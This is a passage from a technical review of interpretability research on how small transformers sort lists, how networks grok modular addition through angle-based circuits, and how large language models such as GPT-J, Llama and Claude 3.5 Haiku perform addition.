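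1. **Initial learning.** In about the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the coefficient rose.
2. **Overlapping heads.** Both measures levelled off. Each head copied numbers from a wide range, and the two ranges partly overlapped.
3. **Vocabulary splitting.** The heads divided the number range into separate stretches, each copied by one head. The loss fell further and the coefficient fell too.
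4. **Copy suppression.** This stage occurred when neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists were on average 2.2 apart, instead of 4.7 as in ordinary random lists. One head's share of the range shrank until its OV circuit turned negative everywhere. It then lowered the scores of the numbers it attended to, while the other head copied the whole range.

Splitting probably helps because it lets a head separate close numbers more clearly. If attention scores fall steadily above the current number, the difference between the scores of two neighbouring numbers is the slope times the gap between the numbers. For weights of a given size, a head can have a steeper slope over a short stretch of numbers than over the whole range. Urdshals and Urdshals found that models trained on smaller gaps had shorter stretches and steeper slopes. The product of slope and mean gap stayed nearly constant for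 mean gaps from about 2 to 18. They did not alter the slopes directly to see whether sorting changed.

Copy suppression is harder to explain, because one head lowers the score of the right answer. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced that head's output with its average, accuracy did not change, but the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less concentrated. The head therefore makes this model's correct predictions slightly more confident. Similar heads in GPT-2 seem to reduce overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the heads in both models adjust confidence to match accuracy. The comparison is loose, because the suppressing heads in GPT-2 come after the copying heads, so their output can depend on what the copying heads added to the residual stream.

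The variation in the gaps strongly affected which arrangement appeared. In one series of experiments, lists had ten numbers and the mean gap was between 4 and 5.2:

| Variance of the gaps | Arrangement at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 6.8 | One head does almost all the sorting |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | Copy suppression |
| 10.8 to 11.0 | Vocabulary splitting |

Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that a second head is less useful when the gaps are more uniform. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small, then shrinks that head's weights. The weakened head can no longer handle its own part of the number range, so it makes small corrections across the whole range or is effectively switched off.

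The mean and variance of the gaps do not determine the outcome by themselves. Lists of ten numbers with a mean gap and variance of 2.2 produced copy suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with almost the same values (2.2 and 2.3) produced a single working head. The length of the lists or the exact distribution of gaps must also matter, unless the difference comes from chance in the initial weights, which Urdshals and Urdshals did not check systematically.

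### Perfect sorters that fail on longer lists

One attention layer is enough to sort distinct numbers, so Gatmiry and colleagues studied what a model does with a second layer. Each layer of their two-layer models had one attention head and one MLP. In most experiments, the models learned to sort 16 different numbers, often drawn from 1 to 256. The models had no position vectors, because a model that relies on absolute positions has not been trained on the extra positions in a longer list.

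All the models that Gatmiry and colleagues analysed sorted lists of 16 numbers perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, accuracy did not change in some models and fell to about zero in the others, with almost no models in between. They call the first type single-stage and the second type two-stage. Every model needed the first attention layer. The training data came in the same order each time, so the initial weights alone determined which type a model became.

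Unlike single-stage models, two-stage models stayed almost perfectly accurate on longer lists, up to the longest possible one, which contains every number in the vocabulary.

Single-stage models have a weakness that shows even on short lists: they cannot reliably sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, such as 41 to 56. Random lists of 16 hardly ever look like that, but long lists increasingly do. If a list contains $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the mean gap between neighbours in sorted order is

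$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

The share of gaps equal to 1 is also easy to calculate. Each of the $N-1$ pairs of consecutive integers is in the list with probability $K(K-1)/(N(N-1))$, so a list contains $K(K-1)/N$ such pairs on average. It has $K-1$ gaps, so the share is $K/N$. For numbers from 1 to 256:

| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
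| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

By this count, a list of 16 contains about one pair of consecutive integers, so a model that sorts such lists perfectly must be able to handle an isolated pair. Larger clusters are much rarer, and only about one list in twenty contains three consecutive integers. The attention weights may explain why these clusters are a problem. At the training length, the first layer of a single-stage model attended noticeably (with a weight above 0.04) to about 3.6 tokens at a time, compared with 1.5 in a two-stage model. On lists eight times as long, the figures were 8.7 and 3.1.

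Even at the training length, the first layer of a single-stage model sometimes attended most to the wrong number, but the model still answered correctly. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that attention collects a few candidates and the MLP layers choose among them. Choosing would become harder with more candidates, though they did not test this part of the explanation directly.

They tested the role of gaps between neighbouring numbers by changing the length of the training lists. After training on lists of 32, single-stage models got 89% of the outputs right on a fully consecutive list, while two-stage models got them all right. The probability of a training list being fully consecutive is about $10^{-39}$, so the two-stage models cannot have learned it as a special case. After training on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, even single-stage models got everything right. But models trained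 on longer lists began to fail at smaller gaps, because large gaps had become rare in their training data. Both types were therefore limited by the gaps they had seen. Two-stage models trained on lists shorter than 16 also did not generalise perfectly.

### What the second attention layer does

In the two-stage models, the layers partly specialise by the size of the gap between a number and the next larger one. When the gap was 1, most of these models still found the next number after Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer. The models needed that layer for larger gaps.

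Interventions supported this division. In 23 two-stage models, the researchers forced each attention layer in turn to attend to a chosen number and checked whether the model then output that number. For the first layer, they changed only the path that reaches the output without going through the second attention layer. This path had some influence at a gap of 1, much less at 10, and almost none at 20. At the larger gaps, redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the output.

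At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to narrow the second layer's search. If the current number is 250 and the next in the list is 262, the first layer might attend partly to 262 and partly to 270. This gives the second layer a rough upper limit, so it only has to find the smallest listed number between 250 and that limit. A narrow range should be easier to rank correctly than the whole vocabulary. At average gaps, the first layer attended most to the right number about 86% of the time, and the second layer about 99.5%.

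To test for such a hint, Gatmiry and colleagues fixed the current number at 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The number the second layer attended to most usually lay between 250 and the forced number. It rose as the forced number rose, then levelled off at about 300. The first layer's choice therefore influences the second layer's search. This pattern did not hold when the forced number was very close to 250. On long, crowded lists, where the next number is always close, how well the first layer handles small gaps may matter more than the hint.

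Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, had earlier found a similar narrowing of attention in models that sorted items by shape, then colour, then texture. In two-layer models, the first layer attended to unsorted items with the same shape as the current one, and the second layer attended almost only to the next item. One-layer models learned which items tend to come first or last but failed in the middle of the list. This is consistent with the finding that one layer can sort plain numbers, because here the model has to compare three properties in order of priority.

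### Steering training towards one procedure

Checking accuracy on lists of 16 cannot tell a developer which type of model training has produced. Gatmiry and colleagues found that they could choose the type in advance by changing the size of the random initial weights. They trained 100 models under each condition, on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 128:

| Initial scale, layer 1 | Initial scale, layer 2 | Two-stage models |
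|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

A likely reason is that a layer with larger initial weights gets larger updates early in training and develops first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has become useful, training doesn't push the second to contribute. In single-stage models, the second attention layer almost never attended to the number the model was about to output, which fits this account. The steered models mostly generalised as expected for their type, but some two-stage models did worse when the second layer's initial weights were too large.

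Whether a model was single-stage or two-stage also depended on how difficult the task was relative to the model's size. Nearly all models were single-stage with a vocabulary of 64 numbers, and most were two-stage with 512. With 256 numbers, all models with 32-entry vectors were two-stage, and none with 80-entry vectors were. Wider vectors give the model more room to represent numbers distinctly, so a single attention layer is more likely to be enough.

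### Finding the minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same architecture to output only the smallest number in a list. The training lists again had 16 numbers, this time drawn from 1 to 4,096 with repeats allowed. Some models again needed the second attention layer and others did not, but the single-stage models did better on long lists, the reverse of the earlier result.

Each type had difficulty with different inputs. Two-stage models made more errors when many numbers were close to the minimum, and single-stage models made more errors on some lists with duplicates. To explain the trouble with duplicates, Gatmiry and colleagues suppose that the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$ and that each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has a score of $a_2$. The minimum then receives the share

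$$\frac{e^{a_1}}{e^{a_1}+n\,e^{a_2}}$$

of their combined attention. It gets more than the copies together only if $e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$a_1-a_2>\log n.$$

With a margin of 5, the minimum gets 94% of the attention when competing with 10 copies of another number, but only 13% when competing with 1,000. The second layer may help two-stage models produce the larger margins that duplicates require.

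The reversal on long lists comes from the two-stage models' difficulty with crowded numbers. In a list of 256 random numbers from 1 to 4,096, neighbours in sorted order are about 16 apart on average, compared with about 240 in a list of 16. Even in the longer list, many copies of any one number are very unlikely. Longer lists therefore expose the two-stage models' weakness with crowded numbers much more than the single-stage models' weakness with duplicates. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open why the extra layer handles duplicates better and crowded numbers worse.

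The margin must grow with the number of competitors that share a score, whether or not they are duplicates. More generally, *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that if every score lies between $m$ and $M$, no token in a list of $n$ tokens can get a weight above $e^{M-m}/n$. A trained model with a finite vocabulary has such limits, so its attention must spread out as the list grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the required margin also grows logarithmically when several tokens are relevant.

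Sorting without duplicates limits this problem, because the list can never be longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 256 numbers, the correct number has at most 255 competitors, and a margin of about 5.5 is enough for it to outweigh them combined. This helps explain how a model with fixed weights can sort lists of every possible length.

Another solution is to sharpen attention as lists get longer. Awasthi and Gupta multiplied the scores by $\beta \log n$, where $n$ is the length of the sequence and the model learns $\beta$. With up to $n$ competitors, the condition above becomes $\beta(a_1-a_2)>1$, which no longer depends on length. On lists of 100, this change raised accuracy from 0% to 45.2% in models trained only to sort, and from 52.4% to 64.8% in models that also learned to name successors. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports a similar benefit in an attention layer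 with hand-set weights. A fixed sharpness that was best for 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, but one that grew with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked for every size tested, up to 364.

Sharpening only helps if the right token already has the highest score. *Attention at Absolute Zero* also describes networks trained to pick the item with the highest priority from sets of at most 16. Training left small errors in their scores, which did no harm while priorities were far apart. With thousands of items, the gaps between neighbouring priorities were smaller than the errors, so the networks ranked them wrongly. Sharper attention would then concentrate on the wrong item.

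### Are simpler solutions better?

Machine learning researchers often expect training to favour simple solutions, and simple solutions to generalise better. The sorting experiments give some support to the first expectation. In the models of Urdshals and Urdshals, the local learning coefficient fell as the heads divided the number range, even without weight decay to keep the weights small. But in the experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues, a slight change in the initial weights reversed the preference for simplicity and made every model use both attention layers. None of their four-layer models with equal initial scales settled on a one-layer solution, although one layer would have been enough.

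The results support the second part less well. If using fewer attention layers counts as simpler, the simpler models generalised better in finding the minimum but worse in sorting. A third task gave a weaker version of the sorting result. The model received a set of coin values and a target, and had to repeatedly subtract the largest coin that did not exceed the amount left. With coins of 1, 5 and 10 and a target of 17, the correct output is 7, 2, 1, 0. Models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but they varied continuously instead of falling into two groups.

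The local learning coefficient is no better at predicting how well a model generalizes. The copy-suppression model had a much lower coefficient than the vocabulary-splitting model, but considerably higher loss on lists with wider gaps than those in its training data. After further training on ordinary lists, the model still used copy suppression.

Adding a head had a different effect from adding a layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, models could be single-stage and still generalise to long lists, even with only one layer. The original failure therefore comes from relying on a single head, not from having only one layer.

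In these experiments, a better way to predict failure on long lists was to find the kinds of input that a model got wrong at the training length, then work out whether they would be more common among longer lists. For the single-stage sorters, a few shuffled lists of 16 consecutive integers would have been enough.

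## Modular addition: from memorised answers to a rule

Modular addition has far fewer possible inputs than sorting, so a network can memorise its whole training set before it learns a rule. The operation works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In addition modulo $p$, the numbers run from 0 to $p-1$, and the answer is the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$, so 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With $p = 113$ there are 12,769 possible sums. Small transformers trained on a fraction of these sums first memorise the answers and then, often much later, start to get the other sums right.

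### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this delay in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights to fill in the tables of a dozen operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. Every number was a separate token, as in the sorting models. They trained the network on a random part of each table and tested it on the rest.

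In one run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect only after almost a million. For much of that time, the loss on unseen examples rose. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking".

The delay depends heavily on the training conditions. This run used no weight decay, because the researchers wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes to training. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of that task's table, training on one percentage point less lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger shares, accuracy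 on seen and unseen examples tended to rise together. For some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the networks did not generalise within the time allowed, even after training on 95% of the examples.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what a grokked network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, on 30% of the sums modulo 113. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The procedure they found replaces numbers with angles:

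1. The embedding places each number on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point at angle $wa$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine the two numbers according to the identities
$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$
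3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score
$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to wrap around at $p$, because adding $p$ to $a+b$ turns the angle by $k$ full circles and leaves the cosine unchanged. The second step needs products such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. A transformer can approximate them because attention weights, which depend on both numbers, multiply the values. The MLP layer can also help, because setting negative sums to zero produces a nonlinear function with product terms.

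One frequency would be enough to identify the answer if the scores were exact, but the margin is small. For $p = 7$ there are only three different frequencies, because $k$ and $7-k$ give the same cosines. The scores depend on how many steps $c$ is from the right answer in either direction:

| Steps from the right answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
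| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

For 5 + 4, the right answer is 2. With $k=1$ alone, 2 scores 1 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, so the softmax gives 2 a probability of 0.31. Tripling the scores raises this to 0.59. Adding the scores from the three frequencies also gives 2 a score of 3, but raises its probability to 0.85, because each frequency gives its highest wrong-answer scores to a different pair of answers.

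The difference is much larger for $p = 113$. With any single frequency, some wrong answer scores 0.998, which leaves a margin of less than 0.002. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues' network used, equally weighted, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved more generally that if a network's frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of $p$. Their bound implies that, for $p = 113$, four random frequencies give a margin above 0.4 at least half the time. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

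### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into its frequencies, to look for waves in the network's weights. Only six frequencies were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of five cosines of the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity.

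The researchers also used ablations to check that the network depends on these frequencies. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the remainder was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

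### Progress while test accuracy is flat

Because they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before the visible jump. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the angle-addition circuit learns to solve the task. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

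| Phase | Passes through the training data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore forms well before the network's answers to unseen sums improve. The memorised part of the network presumably adds misleading scores on those sums until training removes it. Weight decay can explain the removal, because once both methods fit the training data, it favours the one that needs smaller weights. Consistent with this, the sum of squared weights fell sharply during cleanup.

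In these experiments, networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation did not grok. Power and colleagues trained a network on division that did grok without weight decay, though very slowly. They used random batches rather than the full training set, and the resulting noise may have had an effect similar to regularisation. Nanda and colleagues also cite work that attributes some cases of grokking to instability in the optimiser. Weight decay is therefore a common cause of grokking but probably not necessary for it.

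Both progress measures depend on frequencies that the researchers identified in the fully trained network. The measures explain the jump afterwards but don't predict when it will happen, and other tasks would need their own measures.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can also add on a circle without multiplying. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are and so cannot multiply them. The researchers named Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock algorithm and described a second, the Pizza algorithm, in the networks with constant attention.

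The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the average of the two points:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their average lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, and doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The average of 5 and 8 lies on the opposite side, at 195°. Doubling this gives 390°, which is again 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre, so the network has to identify the line, as if finding a pair of opposite pizza slices. An operation like taking absolute values is enough for this, and an MLP layer can do that easily. The score becomes

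$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is a weakness because it can make different sums hard to tell apart. On the clock, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs average to the centre. No two numbers are exactly opposite when $p$ is odd, but pairs that are nearly opposite still get weak scores. Other frequencies can compensate because they arrange the numbers differently. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the embedding of a constant-attention network, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and a network with ordinary attention got every sum right.

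The score formula gives stronger evidence. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity*, which compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings, was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one. *Distance irrelevance*, which is high when the correct answer's logit does not depend on $a-b$, was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. As they gradually changed the strength of attention and the width of the network, these measures shifted abruptly between the two patterns. Some networks used several imperfect Pizzas at once, or methods not based on circles.

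### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but each frequency still narrows the candidates to numbers that are close together on its circle. In the table for $p=7$, frequency 1 favours the right answer and its neighbours, and frequency 2 favours the right answer and the numbers three steps away. Only the right answer is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues found neurons that fit this description in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention.

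Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza networks even represent the sums in the same way. In their model, the input to a first-layer MLP neuron, before the layer sets negative values to zero, is

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R),$$

where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine which numbers activate the neuron most. They proved that if the two phases are equal in every neuron of one frequency, those neurons together carry only the vector sum of the two points. Plotting this sum for all pairs gives a filled disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep the two points separate, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the single circle of the Clock.

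The two phases were usually nearly equal across hundreds of trained networks with ordinary or constant attention. The researchers also examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. For one of its frequencies, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the inputs formed a disc when plotted in those dimensions.

The case for identical mechanisms is less complete than this suggests. In the appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a term in $a+b$, as the Clock algorithm requires. Gradient symmetricity differed strongly between the two kinds of network, although it did not classify every network correctly. From such comparisons, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude in the appendix that neither kind performs vector addition, which is hard to reconcile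 with the disc in their main argument.

Some of the disagreement with Nanda and colleagues may come from measuring at different points. Nanda and colleagues' formulas with products describe the neurons' activity after the layer has set negative values to zero, a step that itself creates products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the input to that step, where a simple sum may fit well. The remaining dispute is how much multiplication happens earlier, in attention. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads approximately computed products, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider attention only a weak source of products.

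In all these studies, the networks usually place numbers on several circles and add up periodic scores. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues mathematically that when a network has learned to give the same sum regardless of the order and grouping of the numbers, its embeddings settle on a closed curve that winds around several circles at once. Clock and Pizza both fit the general description of circles and periodic scores, so whether they count as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The detail matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, since only the Pizza formula predicts difficulty with opposite pairs.

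### Multiplication in the right order

In earlier studies, networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition, which relied on a small set. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the studies found this because they listed the numbers in the wrong order.

Every number from 1 to $p-1$ is a power of some suitable base when $p$ is prime. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are:

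| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, we add their exponents, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, or 3 modulo 6, and the number with exponent 3 is 6. This is correct because 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that, if zero is left out, multiplication modulo $p$ is the same task as addition modulo $p-1$ for a network that receives the numbers as unrelated symbols.

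Nguyen repeated the set-up of Nanda and colleagues with multiplication modulo 113. The network memorised the training examples within about 500 passes and generalised between passes 9,000 and 14,000. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding had no dominant frequencies, and no neuron had more than 85% of its energy at one frequency. After Nguyen reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, four frequencies were dominant and 496 of the 512 neurons exceeded 85%. One of the four frequencies separates even exponents from odd ones exactly, which is possible because the exponents run modulo 112, an even number.

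The same pattern appeared for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of training runs for 113 with different random starts. This evidence comes from patterns in the weights and activations rather than from ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues, so it is weaker evidence that the network depends on these frequencies. It still shows that the earlier absence of a pattern was poor evidence for an unstructured method.

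### Does pretraining show grokking?

Outside these small tables, grokking is harder to produce. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported it in networks trained on images, film reviews and molecules, but only in a somewhat unusual set-up, and the effect was usually weaker. Pretraining a large language model differs further, because the model sees most of its text about once and has no fixed set of training and test examples for any one skill. Researchers who look for grokking there have to decide what takes the place of each:

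| Study | Evidence of fitting the training data | Evidence of generalisation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Accuracy on training equations | Accuracy on held-out equations | Up to about 1,000 times as many steps |
| Li and colleagues | Low, stable loss on samples of training text | Benchmark accuracy after further fine-tuning | Varies between groups of data |
| Muckatira and colleagues | Accuracy on sentence pairs whose key phrase occurs in the training text | Accuracy on pairs whose key phrase does not | 100 to 900 steps |

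Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They matched groups of training texts with similar test questions and found that accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off. They call this local grokking; they found no single moment when the whole model grokked.

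This definition is much looser than the original. A model can have a low loss on a text without having memorised it, and Li and colleagues note that the loss may level off before training reaches some of the text. They also grouped test questions by when the answers became consistently correct, so each group was bound to improve at about that time. Only the delay between matched groups is evidence, and similar wording between a text and a question doesn't establish that the text taught the model to answer it.

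In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the improvement, and that the study had no held-out examples to compare with the training data. They tried to make that comparison with grammar tests. Their models, with 35 to 130 million weights, had to give a higher probability to a correct sentence such as "Paula references Robert" than to "Paula reference Robert". They counted a pair as exposed if the key phrase from either sentence, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", occurred word for word in the training text.

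The researchers selected six of 67 grammar tests, using criteria meant mainly to find cases where a transition could be observed during the 2,000 training steps. In five of the six, exposed pairs reached 80% accuracy earlier than unexposed ones. Randomly dividing the same pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced delays as long. The sixth test showed no delay.

This comparison is closer to the original one, but, as Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge, an unexposed phrase can still follow a rule the model has met elsewhere. The model may have read thousands of other sentences in which a verb agrees with its subject. Exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier for reasons unrelated to memorisation, and random divisions don't control for that. The researchers also counted exposure over the whole training period, so some exposed phrases may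 have first appeared after accuracy had already risen.

Copying may offer a better parallel, because researchers already know its circuit. Lv and colleagues (2025), as cited by Muckatira and colleagues, argue that language models learn to copy in a grokking-like way as induction heads form. Li and colleagues report that the study used a transformer with 162 million weights, trained on 40 billion tokens.

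## Addition and multiplication in large language models

Small transformers trained only on modular addition place numbers on circles and add the angles. Language models learn ordinary addition from sums in their training text, and several research groups have studied whether they add in a similar way. In most of these experiments, the model answers without writing any steps, so it has to produce each token of the answer in one pass through its layers.

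### Rules in single neurons

According to Nikankin and colleagues, language models' answers to arithmetic problems come from many neurons that each follow a partial rule. They tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each middle and late MLP layer, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. An automatic procedure compared the activity of these neurons with a list of simple rules, such as "the first number is even", and found a match for 91% of the neurons.

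Ablations showed that the neurons matched to a rule affect the model's answers. When the researchers turned off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. Several rules contribute to each answer, so one rule's neurons don't fully determine it.

The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, so missing rules did not explain its mistakes. However, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, whereas the small grokking networks memorised answers first.

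### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same kind of computation in terms of geometry. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In each model, nine quantities describe much of how the network represents a number $a$: the number itself, and a sine and cosine for each of four periods,

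$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

A line combined with a circle gives a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call this version with four circles a generalised helix. They propose that the models add numbers as the Clock networks do, by adding angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Numbers at that angle |
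|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

As in modular addition, the extra circles help separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100 but on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

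To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced its activity at the first number with the helix for a different number. The logit of the answer that matched the new number rose by up to 7.2. Inserting the model's real activity for that number raised it by up to 8.3, and a fitted polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits for possible answers.

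This explanation is incomplete because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that does the adding. They suppose that the MLP layers use the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Outside addition and subtraction, the helix was a less complete description. In GPT-J, it did worse on multiplying by 1.5 and on integer division than a general statistical summary of the same size.

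### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such models often have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement for the MLP layers, made of 30 million simpler units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then checked their explanations by changing features in the original model.

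For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side:

1. On one path, features respond to the approximate size of the numbers. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
2. On the other path, features respond to the last digits. They activate a feature for a 6 plus a 9, which works like one entry in a table of one-digit sums and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
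3. The two results together favour 95.

If "near 92" covers the numbers from 88 to 97, for instance, only 95 ends in 5. In school addition, the tens digits 3 and 5 add up to 8, and a carried 1 makes 9. No feature on the traced paths represents the carried 1. The rough estimate is of the whole sum, so it already includes the effect of the carry.

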